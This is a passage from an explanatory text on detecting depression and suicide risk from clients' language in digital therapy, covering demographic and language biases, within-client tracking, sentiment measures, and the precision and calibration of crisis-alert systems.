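White participants with more severe depression used "I" more, but Black participants' use of "I" did not vary with depression. Five groups of negative words, including words about worthlessness, despair and not belonging, showed the same pattern. The researchers also trained models on each group's posts and tested them on both groups. The table shows how closely predictions from words and topics correlated with PHQ-9 scores.

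| Model trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The first model explained about 15% of the variance for White participants and under 2% for Black participants. Each group had 434 people, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Black participants also used "I" more, so software that treated frequent use as a warning sign would flag Black writers more often, even though how often they used it was unrelated to their depression.

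Training on Black participants' posts did not solve the problem. If their depression showed in different words, a model trained on those posts should have learned at least some of them. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language at all, or may show in features the study did not examine, such as tone of voice.

In published replies, Wang (2024) and De Freitas (2024) consider the first suggestion premature. Wang, in *Large language models for depression prediction*, points out that the model trained on Black participants' posts oddly did better on White participants, and that the original paper omits details needed to find out why, such as the size of the training set. Wang also argues that the researchers should have tried stronger language models. De Freitas, in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that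 Facebook posts are public and that people who face racism have extra reason to keep mental illness out of them. Private messages and therapy might reveal much more.

De Freitas's explanation is plausible and fits the pattern of cues changing with the setting, but neither reply includes new data. Results from Facebook posts don't establish whether software can detect depression in Black clients' therapy messages.

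The questionnaire may also contribute to the gap. *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups*, a later British study, examined people who had a history of depression by the researchers' criteria. A standard questionnaire was less likely to detect it in Black and South Asian participants than in White participants. That questionnaire was not the PHQ-9, which may not have the same fault. But if a questionnaire measures depression less accurately in one group, software judged against it will appear less accurate for that group even when the group's text is just as informative.

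Rai and colleagues compared people by race, which is different from comparing them by dialect, because not all Black Americans write in African American Language. Still, one of their word groups, which they interpret as self-criticism, includes "i'ma" alongside "mess" and "wreck". "I'ma" means "I'm going to" and is common in African American Language, so a writer could raise the count for this group just by mentioning plans. Gong and colleagues' warning about unreliable emotion labels, described earlier, concerned the same dialect.

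### Languages that leave out "I"

The best-known cue, the word "I", is often missing in some languages for grammatical reasons. Korean speakers, for example, can leave it out when the subject is clear. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between the use of "I" and the severity of depression in Korean patients, and offers this as one explanation. All the patients had bipolar disorder, which may also have weakened the link. As expected, depression was associated with more negative emotion words and fewer positive ones.

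*Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* did not find "I" to be an important cue either. It notes that depressed users of the social network Weibo often omitted the subject of a sentence, and that Chinese writers also use first-person pronouns to show closeness to the reader. English speakers drop "I" in quick messages too, so the cue may be weakest in the kind of text that therapy apps collect.

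*Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, a study of the German service krisenchat, found that children and young people who used "I" more were more likely to have psychiatric symptoms. But girls used "I" more than boys did, so using the same cut-off for everyone would pick out more girls partly because of how they write.

Asking users directly about depression avoids the problem of missing pronouns, but the question is hard to translate into some languages. Nearly all of Gu and colleagues' participants spoke English as their first language, and *Language-related eligibility criteria in UK randomised trials* notes that many South Asian languages have no direct equivalent of "depression", the central word in Gu and colleagues' question. An app could ask about sleep, interest and sadness instead, but its developers would need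 to test the new questions with speakers of each language.

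## Following one client over time

Most of the correlations in the last section come from comparing people with one another. But a therapist who already knows a client usually wants to find out whether that client is doing better or worse than last month. A cue that helps distinguish between people can be nearly useless for tracking changes in one person.

### Differences among clients and changes in one

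The table below shows invented data for three clients over nine weeks. Each cell gives the average sentiment of the client's messages, from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), followed by the client's symptom score at the end of the period, where higher is worse.

| Client | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–6 | Weeks 7–9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 22 | 3, 25 | 1, 25 | 2, 24 |
| Ben | 4, 17 | 6, 17 | 5, 14 | 5, 16 |
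| Cara | 8, 6 | 7, 9 | 9, 9 | 8, 8 |

Clients whose messages are more positive on average have fewer symptoms, which is a *between-person* relation. But the *within-person* correlation between sentiment and symptoms is exactly zero for all three clients. Ana's symptoms, for example, were equally bad in her most positive period and her most negative one. Pooling the nine pairs of sentiment and symptom scores gives a correlation of −0.93, which a company could mistake for proof that its software tracks clients' progress.

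To separate the two relations, researchers subtract each client's average from that client's scores. Ana's sentiment scores become 0, +1 and −1, which reflect only her own changes. A statistical model can then use these deviations to estimate the effect of changes within a client, and the clients' averages of 2, 5 and 8 to estimate the effect of differences among clients.

The same subtraction makes a client's score easier to interpret. A sentiment of 4 would be Ana's best result so far but a sharp drop for Cara. A rule that marked every score below 4 would mark Ana in all three periods and miss a fall from 8 to 4 in Cara. But a personal baseline shows only change. If Ana was severely depressed when she joined and still is, her line can stay close to its usual level.

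Researchers still publish correlations that pool sessions from different clients. Faust and colleagues scored 751 therapy sessions from 94 clients and found that more positive client language went with less distress on a 45-item questionnaire (a correlation of −0.31). They did not separate differences among clients from changes within them. Repeating the analysis on clients with five sessions or fewer gave −0.32, which limits the influence of clients with many sessions but can't show whether anyone's language changed along with their distress. *Using computerized text analysis to examine associations* reports a study that did separate the two, using 729 sessions from 58 clients, and found that clients' use of "I" and of emotion words varied with their own distress.

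### Distanced language

The largest tests of this kind use messages from 6,229 Talkspace clients who were in therapy between 2016 and 2019. Clients received the PHQ-8 and GAD-7 about every three weeks, and the researchers included only people who had completed at least three rounds over six weeks or more. They added the two scores to get a combined score from 0 to 45. The average combined score fell from 22.2 at the start to 15.2 at the last questionnaire, about nine weeks later.

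In *Linguistic measures of psychological distance track symptom levels and treatment outcomes*, Nook, Hull and colleagues (2022) used the word-count measure described earlier to study psychological distance in these messages. They first analysed messages from 3,729 clients, then publicly registered their plan before repeating the analysis on the other 2,500.

Clients whose language was more distanced overall had fewer symptoms, with standardised effects (which can be read roughly like correlations) of −0.20 and −0.21 in the two samples. When a client's language became more distanced than usual, the effects were only −0.04 and −0.06.

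Nook and colleagues suggest that noise may have weakened the within-person effects. Each client completed only three to five questionnaires, and a message about rescheduling counted as much as one about a divorce. The true effects may be larger, but a therapy app would have to work with the same kind of data. Abdou and colleagues used an LLM to rate the first sample and found similar effects, −0.21 between clients and −0.06 within them.

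Nook and colleagues also tested whether increasingly distanced language could account for the fall in symptoms. It did not in the first sample, and in the second it accounted for 0.5% of the fall. They then sorted clients into four groups based only on how distanced their language was over time. Clients whose language started fairly distanced and became much more so improved the most, but group membership explained less than half a percent of the differences in improvement. An effect this small could not support a tool that identifies people in need from language alone, though Nook and colleagues see their findings as a foundation for such tools.

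Sentiment may be a better cue than distance. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* reports that human ratings of the sentiment in people's short descriptions of themselves predicted later depression once the researchers accounted for current depression, while distance in those descriptions did not.

### Thirteen measures of sentiment

In August 2026, Vartiainen and colleagues published a study of sentiment in about 760,000 messages from the same 6,229 clients, using the same two samples as Nook and colleagues. They scored the messages with 13 sentiment measures and averaged each client's scores over the weeks before each questionnaire.

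The table shows standardised effects for eight of the measures, with the first sample's result before the second's. In the two middle columns, a negative number means more positive language went with fewer symptoms. In the last column, a positive number means clients' language became more positive during therapy.

| Measure | Type | Between clients | Within a client | Change over therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
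| VADER | Word list with added rules | −0.40, −0.37 | −0.09, −0.07 | 0.07, 0.06 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Prompted LLM | −0.39, −0.37 | −0.05, −0.06 | 0.01, 0.00 |
| DistilBERT | Trained language model | −0.34, −0.31 | −0.08, −0.09 | 0.05, 0.13 |
| NRC | Word list | −0.30, −0.28 | −0.02, −0.03 | 0.01, 0.00 |
| Naive Bayes | Simple trained classifier | −0.26, −0.25 | 0.01, 0.00 | −0.04, −0.05 |
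| SVM-R | Simple trained model | −0.25, −0.28 | −0.07, −0.07 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| LIWC | Word list | −0.22, −0.23 | −0.05, −0.06 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| SentiWordNet | Word list | −0.19, −0.18 | −0.04, −0.05 | 0.04, 0.05 |

Across all 13 measures, the between-person effects ranged from −0.18 to −0.40 and the within-person effects from about zero to −0.09. A measure that distinguishes clients well may not track changes in one client well. For example, NRC had a stronger between-person effect than SVM-R in the first sample (−0.30 against −0.25), but a much weaker within-person effect (−0.02 against −0.07).

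### The effect in questionnaire points

VADER's within-person effect was −0.09, meaning that when a client's sentiment was one standard deviation above that client's own average, symptoms were 0.09 standard deviations lower than in an ordinary period. If sentiment follows a bell curve, about one period in six is at least that positive.

The effect's size in points depends on which standard deviation Vartiainen and colleagues used to standardise it. They name their software package but not the setting. If the package used the spread of all symptom scores, about 10 points, the effect is 0.9 points on the 45-point scale. Nook and colleagues, working with the same questionnaires, used a setting based on how far clients' scores vary around their own averages. That spread has to be smaller than the spread of all scores. If it is 7 points, for example, the effect is about 0.6 points.

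Either way, the strongest within-person effect for client sentiment comes to less than one point. The strongest between-person effect, −0.40, comes to as much as 4 points. The average client improved by 7 points over the study.

Even the small within-person effect may partly reflect the general course of therapy. Symptoms fell over the weeks, and sentiment rose slightly on most measures. Two things that both drift over nine weeks will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. The model of sentiment and symptoms, as Vartiainen and colleagues describe it, did not adjust for time in therapy.

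### Improvement depends on the measure

Eight of the 13 measures showed clients' language becoming more positive during therapy. Four showed no clear change, and one, Naive Bayes, showed it becoming more negative. The second sample gave the same split. The same messages could therefore produce a chart of the average client that rises, stays flat or falls, depending on which measure a company chose.

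Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the measures score a message. Llama could label each message only as positive or negative, so a client who moved from despair to ordinary sadness would have stayed in the same category. The prompt was also very basic, and a reviewer commented in Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* (2026) that a larger model or another prompt might give different results.

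A single score can also hide what changed. Vartiainen and colleagues measured positive and negative language separately and found that clients' negative language decreased over time, but their positive language did not change significantly. A therapist would probably want to know whether a client had stopped describing dread or started describing pleasure.

Agreement with human readers could help in choosing a measure, but the researchers had no human labels for the therapy messages, so they tested the measures on 68,219 labelled sentences from film reviews. They conclude that measures that detect sentiment better also tend to track symptoms better, but their published figures support this only weakly. Across the 13 measures, F1 on the film reviews correlates at about 0.5 with the strength of the within-person effect. Without DistilBERT and SVM-R, which were trained on some of those reviews,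 the correlation is about 0.2. Thirteen measures are too few for a firm conclusion, but a good score on film reviews clearly doesn't guarantee that a measure can track a client's symptoms over time.

### The therapist's side of the conversation

Vartiainen and colleagues also scored the therapists' messages. On 8 of the 13 measures in each sample, a client's changing symptoms were more strongly associated with the therapist's sentiment than with the client's own. With LIWC, for instance, the within-person effects were −0.10 and −0.11 for therapists' language and −0.05 and −0.06 for clients'.

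The researchers think therapists were probably adapting their tone to what clients told them. A therapist who hears that a client has slept well and gone back to work will write something encouraging. If an app calculates sentiment from the whole conversation, its trend line will partly reflect the therapist's own impressions, which the therapist may mistake for independent confirmation.

The gap in positivity between therapist and client shows how a relation found among clients can reverse within a client. Clients whose therapists wrote much more positively than they did tended to have more symptoms than other clients. But on 7 of the 13 measures in the first sample, a client had fewer symptoms in periods when the therapist was more positive than usual relative to the client, while two measures showed the opposite. Perhaps severely depressed clients write so negatively that any therapist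 sounds cheerful by comparison, while a particular client's progress gives the therapist something to praise. A manager who saw only the comparison among clients might tell therapists to sound less positive, but the changes within clients don't support that advice.

Abdou and colleagues found a larger within-person effect, −0.16, for how much therapists encouraged clients to step back from their problems. But this encouragement increased considerably over the course of therapy while symptoms fell, so the fact that both changed over time could explain much of the link.

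### Which came first

If changes in language come before changes in symptoms, a trend line could give therapists an early warning. Vartiainen and colleagues tested this with a model that first removes each client's usual levels of sentiment and symptoms. It then estimates whether unusually negative messages precede a worse score on the next questionnaire, and whether a worse score precedes more negative messages.

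Four steps between questionnaires and two samples gave eight estimates in each direction. Client sentiment predicted later symptoms at a statistically significant level in four of the eight, while symptoms predicted later sentiment in one of the eight. The link from sentiment to later symptoms was significant in both samples only at the third step (−0.15 and −0.16), and there was no sign of it at the first step, when an early warning might be most useful.

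The results for the last step are unreliable. Only 35 clients completed five questionnaires, and one estimated correlation between therapist sentiment and symptoms in the final period was −1.38, below the minimum possible value of −1. The researchers also did not register this analysis in advance.

Even if negative language consistently appeared before symptoms worsened, that would not show that the language made people worse. Suppose a client's relationship ends in week 7. Their messages turn gloomy that evening, while poor sleep and low mood build up over the following weeks and appear in a later questionnaire. The breakup caused both changes, so persuading the client to write more cheerfully would not prevent the symptoms.

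Reviewers raised this problem before publication. The paper's original title said that sentiment analysis could "reliably reflect and explain symptom changes". One reviewer asked how sentiment could both measure symptoms and explain them, and another objected that "explain" suggests a cause. According to Communications Psychology's file, the authors responded by presenting sentiment as a marker of symptoms instead of a mechanism of change. But the published paper says that "positive therapist sentiment can enhance treatment outcomes", which an observational study cannot show.

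### Emotion trajectories in 12,043 patients

Averaging over three weeks can hide a client's swings between hope and despair. *Language Markers of Emotion Flexibility Predict Depression and Anxiety Treatment Outcomes* (Brindle, Bonanno and colleagues, 2026) kept more of this detail in a study of 12,043 Talkspace patients with a diagnosis of depression or anxiety and a PHQ-9 or GAD-7 score of at least 10. A small language model rated everything a patient wrote between two therapist messages from 0 to 1 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. The researchers do not report checking these scores against human readers or the patients' own reports.

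An algorithm then grouped patients by how their scores changed over 12 weeks. The researchers set the number of groups at two for simplicity, so the study does not show that patients naturally fall into two types. The larger group, with 8,230 patients, expressed more joy and less anger and disgust than the other 3,813. After comparing the groups' outcomes, Brindle and colleagues named the larger one "improving" and the smaller one "non-response".

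The two groups differed much less than these names suggest. The odds of a clinically significant improvement in depression were 13% lower in the "non-response" group. Since 33% of all patients improved by this standard, that means roughly 34% of the "improving" group did, compared with 31% of the "non-response" group.

The average symptom scores in the paper's supplement are even closer. The total for the nine depression items fell from 13.6 to 9.6 points in the "improving" group and from 13.6 to 9.7 in the "non-response" group. No individual depression or anxiety symptom differed significantly between the groups at the end.

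The study also does not show that language can predict an outcome early. The algorithm grouped patients using messages from all 12 weeks, and the researchers measured outcomes over the same period. A therapist deciding in week 3 whether to change the treatment could not have known which group a patient would end up in. To test this, researchers would have to group patients using only their first few weeks of messages and then follow their later symptoms.

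Expressed sadness rose in both groups, and it rose faster in the "improving" one. Patients may write more openly about sad things as they come to trust a therapist, so a rising sadness line on an emotion chart does not necessarily mean that therapy is failing.

### Reading a trend line

A therapist looking at a dip in a chart has to consider whether the client's language has really changed and, if so, what the change might indicate about the client.

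Averaging messages helps with the first problem. Clients in Vartiainen and colleagues' study sent about 40 messages every three weeks. Suppose the sentiment scores of a client's messages have a standard deviation of 2 points on a 10-point scale. If the messages are independent, the average of 40 has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 (2 divided by the square root of 40). A one-point drop in that average is unlikely to be chance, whereas nearly a third of single messages would fall at least one point below the client's usual level. Real averages vary more than this because messages are not fully independent. A client may write 15 of them about the same argument.

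A clear fall in a client's average sentiment score over three weeks suggests that their messages have been more negative than usual. It does not establish that their depression is worse, because in the Talkspace data even a change of one standard deviation corresponded to less than one questionnaire point. The therapist could reread the messages, ask the client about the past few weeks, and check whether the next questionnaire shows the same change.

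Good design can make mistakes in reading the chart less likely. The chart should compare each client with their own past, show how many messages each point is based on, leave out the therapist's messages, and mark the questionnaire scores on the same timeline. Early in therapy, it should also show that the baseline is uncertain. Vartiainen and colleagues calculated each client's average from all the periods in the study, including later ones, but an app in week 4 has data from only the first few weeks.

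A single dip in a daily chart supports very few conclusions. The Thursday message would cause such a dip, but the therapist can learn more by reading the message itself.

Some single messages need an immediate response because of what they say. If a client writes about wanting to die, the therapist should act on it even if the three-week average is the most positive so far.

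## From a score to an alert

Therapists can't read every message the moment it arrives, so large platforms use software to find the ones that may be urgent. The software gives each message or client a score, and a score above a chosen *threshold* raises a *flag*, such as an urgent notice to the therapist. How often the flags are right depends on the software, the threshold, and how common the condition is among the people being screened.

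### The same software in two groups

Suppose software screens 1,000 clients for a condition. It flags 80% of the clients who have it (its *sensitivity*, or recall) and clears 90% of those who don't (its *specificity*).

| | 5% have the condition | 30% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Clients with the condition | 50 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 240 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong flags | 95 | 70 |
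| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 30% | 77% |

Most flags in the first group are wrong, even though the software works equally well in both groups. Wrong flags come from clients without the condition, and the first group has more of these clients. If a company tests its software at a depression clinic and then runs it on everyone who downloads an app, the share of wrong flags rises from the figure in the right-hand column towards the one in the left.

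Many researchers test on equal numbers of people with and without the condition, which makes the software look even better. With 500 of each, it would raise 400 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 89%.

When a tool looks for something very rare, many of its flags can be wrong even if its specificity is excellent. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, collected what American teenagers typed on their phones. Of 171,468 hand-labelled entries, 749 (0.44%) concerned suicide. A word list written for teenagers found 86% of these, and so did GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The published figures imply that the list wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the other entries and GPT-4o mini about 0.7%. Because of this small difference, 57% of the list's flags were right, compared with 36% of GPT-4o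 mini's.

### What each mistake costs

Raising the threshold reduces wrong flags but misses more cases. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a higher threshold in the 5% group would miss 20 clients instead of 10 but raise 19 wrong flags instead of 95. In the table, each wrong flag counts as one unit of harm.

| | Missed cases | Wrong flags | Cost if a miss is 20 times as bad | Cost if a miss is twice as bad |
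|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 10 | 95 | 295 | 115 |
| Higher threshold | 20 | 19 | 419 | 59 |
| No flags at all | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

The lower threshold is best if a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrong flag, but if a miss is only twice as bad, the higher threshold is best and the lower one is worse than having no software. A miss might be 20 times as bad for a suicidal crisis, but probably not for low motivation.

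The same reasoning gives a rule for a single message. If its chance of being a true case is p, leaving it unflagged has an expected harm of 20 × p, and flagging it has an expected harm of 1 × (1 − p). Flagging does less expected harm when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. A sensible threshold for crises can therefore be far below 50%.

Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) describe in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* how the American telehealth company Cerebral chose this ratio. The team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis, and settled on 20 after discussing the answers. The ratio is a value judgement, and nobody asked patients, who bear the harm of a missed crisis and some of the burden of a needless alarm.

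### Crisis messages at Cerebral

Crises are relatively easy for software to detect because people often state them outright. Cerebral's staff counted a message as a crisis if it suggested suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence or self-injury. They also counted ambiguous messages such as "I need help".

Cerebral's system first kept only messages that contained at least one of about 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness". A simple classifier then scored those messages by their words and short phrases. Every ten minutes, the system posted messages that scored above a threshold to a chat channel, where crisis specialists read them and marked each alert as appropriate or not.

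In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, of which about 0.55% were crises. Among the 9,795 that passed the filter, 5.4% were crises. The classifier caught 97.5% of those crises and correctly raised no alert for 97% of the other messages, so 66% of its alerts were right. At the original rate of 0.55%, only about 15% of alerts would have been right with the same sensitivity and specificity, so much of the alerts' accuracy came from the crude first filter.

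The 97.5% sensitivity appears to leave out crises that the filter discarded. Swaminathan and colleagues give two different counts of these, 4 and 28. Including them would lower the whole system's sensitivity to about 97% or 93%. The true figure could be lower still, because the researchers learned of a missed crisis only if a staff member noticed and reported it, and they counted every other unflagged message as harmless.

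Specialists typically dealt with a flagged message 8 to 13 minutes after the patient sent it. Before Cerebral introduced the system, replies to chat messages took more than nine hours on average. The earlier figure is an average, which a few very slow replies can raise a great deal, while the later one is a median, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Swaminathan and colleagues also cite a system at Crisis Text Line that cut the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3. Their own study did not measure whether faster replies at Cerebral led to fewer hospital visits or suicide attempts.

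### A test that was too hard

The Cerebral team tested the system on 481 messages, about a third of them crises, before using it. It did badly, with an AUROC of 0.82 and a specificity of only 12%, meaning it flagged nearly nine in ten of the non-crisis messages. In everyday use, the AUROC was 0.975.

The test messages were unusually hard to classify. To find enough crises, the researchers collected what patients wrote in the week before a known crisis, so many of the "harmless" messages came from people who were already in serious distress. Most everyday messages are easier to recognize as harmless, such as "Thanks for helping me meet with someone".

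The researchers checked this explanation by randomly removing harmless messages from the October data until crises made up a third of those left, and the AUROC fell to 0.82. This is puzzling because AUROC compares a random crisis message with a random harmless one, so removing harmless messages at random should hardly change it. The difficulty of the messages is still the more plausible explanation, but this check does not support it.

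Too many true cases in a test set make precision look better than it will be in practice, and unusually difficult harmless messages make specificity look worse. The most reliable test uses a run of ordinary messages from the platform where the software will be used.

### What a score of 20% should mean

A score of 0.2 can be read as a 20% chance only if the software is *calibrated*, meaning that about 20 of every 100 messages with that score are true cases. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score, for example, would leave the AUROC unchanged.

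Cerebral's classifier was trained on messages of which about a third were crises, a higher share than in actual use, so its scores were too high. The study's calibration figures imply that a message scored 0.2 had roughly a 6% chance of being a crisis. This did little harm to yes-or-no alerts, because the most worrying messages still got the highest scores, but it would have misled a therapist who was shown "20% risk".

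Poor calibration also makes the rule for choosing a threshold unreliable, because the 4.8% cut-off assumes that scores are real probabilities. The Cerebral team instead searched for the cut-off with the lowest weighted total of errors, which was a score of 0.01. A company can correct its scores by comparing them with what happened after recent messages, but it has to keep checking. The daily precision of Cerebral's alerts ranged from 48% to 85% within one month, partly because daily numbers were small. Arnaout and colleagues recommend monitoring such tools for changes in who uses them and how people write.

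### Does the software know the whole subject?

A detector can score well overall and still miss an obvious way of expressing a problem if few people in the test set used it. An eating disorder detector, for example, might recognise "weight" and "eating" but not "anorexia". Psychologists expect a questionnaire to cover the full range of what it measures, which they call *content validity*. *Text Psychometrics*, by Low, Mair and colleagues, introduces a way to test software for content validity.

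The researchers used conversations from Crisis Text Line, which counsellors had labelled with issues such as suicide, bullying or grief. For each of 13 issues, they tested how well software could distinguish conversations about that issue from others, using balanced test sets of 600 conversations. They then gave the software words and phrases that clinicians had unanimously rated as typical of the issue, and counted how many it recognised.

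| Method | Average AUROC on conversations | Typical phrases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to one typical phrase | 0.82 | 51% |
| LIWC word counts, trained on 4,000 conversations | 0.82 | 77% |
| Gemma, an LLM with 7 billion parameters | 0.82 | 91% |
| Similarity to many typical phrases | 0.82 | 100% |

All four methods look equally good by the usual measure, but the first missed half of the obvious phrases. The averages also obscure gaps on individual issues. For one issue, Gemma recognised only 50% of the phrases.

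The perfect score in the last row means little, because the researchers tested that method on the same list of phrases it used. The test also can't detect false alarms. Software that reacts to every mention of "anorexia" would score well, even if it flagged a client who wrote that a sister had recovered from it. Clinicians also may not know the phrases their clients use. The teenagers in Bloom and colleagues' study wrote "sewerslidal" for "suicidal", and a list written by adults could easily lack that spelling.

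### Writing about suicide and attempting it

Software that detects a statement about suicide has not predicted an attempt. Many people who mention suicide are joking, worrying about a friend or describing the past, and some people who attempt it have told nobody.

Trained staff in a study by Bloom and colleagues read all 8,247 entries that the study's word list had flagged in one group of teenagers. Just over half concerned suicide. Of these, an estimated 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5% sincerely expressed the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. These figures suggest that roughly one flagged entry in 13 was the kind a clinician would most want to find. Teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour had more flagged entries, but the odds that any given entry was flagged were only about a third higher for them than for the others.

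Low and colleagues came closer to predicting danger. In their second study, they tested which of 49 known risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness and access to lethal means, distinguish the most urgent crisis conversations. Software scored how closely each conversation matched typical phrases for each factor, and a model combined the scores with counts of words and messages. The test set had 2,358 conversations with suicidal people, 206 of which (9%) had ended with a request for emergency services. The model did about as well with the first three quarters of a conversation as with all of it, so it might alert a supervisor earlier.

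Mentions of lethal means contributed most to the predictions, followed by substance use and overdose. Hopelessness and active suicidal thoughts contributed far less. Everyone in the study had expressed a wish to die, so such statements could do little to separate the two groups, and their small contribution doesn't show that suicidal thoughts matter little. Talk of means was bound to be a strong cue because the researchers had used access to means to define the groups. The comparison group included only people with no plan, no means and no time in mind. Leaving out people in between, such as those with a plan but no means, also made the groups easier to tell apart.

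The outcome was a Crisis Text Line supervisor's decision to call for help, not a suicide attempt, so a model that predicts it well is useful only if those decisions are good. Low and colleagues leave open whether the model should be used, because precision tends to be low for rare outcomes and an emergency intervention can do harm. They recommend weighing benefits against harms, as in the table above.

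Studies that try to predict actual attempts mostly use health records instead of messages. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 of them, covering 35 million records. The models' specificity was between 91% and 95%, but their sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%.

Spittal and colleagues used the *likelihood ratio* to show what this means in practice. It is the share of people with the condition who are flagged, divided by the share of people without it who are flagged. In the worked example above, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8, so a flag multiplies the odds of having the condition by 8. The models they reviewed had ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. The table shows how often flags would be right with a ratio of 10.

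| Outcome within a year | How common it is | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

Spittal and colleagues conclude that such models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommend that hospitals assess the needs of everyone they treat for self-harm, whatever a model predicts. Their review does not show that alerts about explicit messages are useless. A client who writes "I want to end it now" needs a reply because of what the message says, even if most people who write it will not attempt suicide.

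### Results from other platforms

Talkspace's alert system has run since 2019. In *Just in time crisis response* (Bantilan, Malgaroli and colleagues), experts rated the suicide risk in messages from 1,864 patients, and a model trained on 85,216 labelled sentences reached an AUROC of 0.83. In a press release, Talkspace (2023) reported this as "83% accuracy", which is a different measure. If the scores of risky and ordinary sentences follow bell curves of equal width, a model with that AUROC would have to flag about 31% of ordinary sentences to catch 80% of the risky ones. Talkspace's model may do better on everyday messages, as Cerebral's did, but the company gives no precision or recall. It also reports that more than half of the flagged clients who stayed in care improved, but not how many similar clients improved without a flag.

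Newer systems use LLMs. After each conversation with the wellness chatbot Sona, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reads the transcript and alerts a clinician if it finds evidence of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) followed 650 users for 30 days, all with at least mild symptoms. The system raised 284 alerts about 172 people. Of these alerts, 234 came from the PHQ-9 question about suicidal thoughts and only 50 from conversations. Clinicians first tried to contact people after 11.5 minutes on average and reached 42% of them. Eight of the 50 conversation alerts came at weekends, when no clinicians were on duty.

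Clinicians completed 71 follow-up assessments. They found neither recent suicidal thoughts nor a past attempt in 30, one or the other but no current thoughts in 40, and current suicidal thoughts in one. That person's alerts had come from the questionnaire, not from a conversation. Glasner and colleagues don't report separate results for the 21 assessments that followed conversation alerts, so the precision of those alerts is unknown.

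The Sona system caught all 58 test dialogues with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 others. But the comparison left out dialogues that experts had placed between the two groups, which are the hardest to judge. If one conversation in 1,000 involved active suicidal thoughts, even an error rate of 2 in 309 would produce six or seven false alerts for every real one.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) searched 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, for cases that its separate safety classifier had missed. Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. The classifier's fast first stage flags anything possibly relevant, and a slower LLM then removes false alarms. Another LLM marked 800 conversations as possibly involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The classifier had caught 456 of these. Clinicians read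 the other 344 and found 80 real cases. If all 456 catches were right, the classifier had found 85% of the real cases among the marked conversations, and if some were wrong, it had found a smaller share.

The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in that code, the chatbot recognised it but the classifier did not flag it. Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800, but many of the 800 conversations involved no risk. Among real cases, the rate is 3 in 536, or 0.56%, and it could be higher because nobody read the 19,200 conversations the LLM had not marked.

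None of these studies shows that alerts based on text improve people's health. The nearest evidence comes from the American platform Spring Health, which flags people by questionnaire. *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings* (Graupensperger, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2025) followed 6,131 people who had reported suicidal thoughts. Staff reached 49% of them within 24 hours. Over the next six months, suicidal thoughts recurred in an estimated 17.0% of those reached and 22.6% of the others. The researchers, all from the company, adjusted for differences such as initial risk and optimism about treatment. But people who answer a call from a stranger may also differ in ways nobody measured, such as having a more stable life.

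### Giving no reading

Besides flagging a message or passing it, software can withhold a reading when the score is close to the threshold, when there is too little text, or when the message is unlike anything in the training data, such as one in another dialect or a private code.

Developers can detect such cases by running several models, and withhold the reading when the results differ widely. They can also use *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible labels large enough to include the right one in, for example, 95% of cases. If the set for a message contains both "crisis" and "no crisis", the result is inconclusive. The 95% rate holds only while new messages resemble those used to set up the method.

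Withholding readings can make software look better than it is. Suppose a system gives a reading for 600 of 1,000 messages and gets 570 right. Its accuracy on those 600 is 95%, but someone else has to assess the 400 hardest messages. A company should therefore report how often its software gives no reading as well as how accurate its readings are.

The next step depends on the stakes. If there may be a crisis, the app has to act even without a reading. Low and colleagues suggest that when a model predicts high risk with high uncertainty, an expert should look at the case before anyone starts the planned intervention. For an estimate of depression, the app can ask the client. The Thursday message, for example, contains no statement about suicide, and its 16 words are too few to support an estimate of depression, so the app could leave the score blank and offer the client a PHQ-9.

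## When clinicians act on a reading

A reading usually affects a client's care only when somebody acts on it. That person is often a therapist with a full caseload who sees a label or summary just before a session, or an alert between sessions. The client's care then depends on how often the software is wrong and what the therapist does when it is.

### Trusting too much and too little

*Over-reliance* means accepting a software reading when the available evidence should have raised doubt, whether or not the reading is correct. For example, a therapist who accepts the label "perfectionism" because of one missed deadline has over-relied, even if the client turns out to be a perfectionist. If the therapist instead checks the label "sad" against a message and finds nothing to contradict it, accepting it is not over-reliance, even if the client later explains that the message was a joke.

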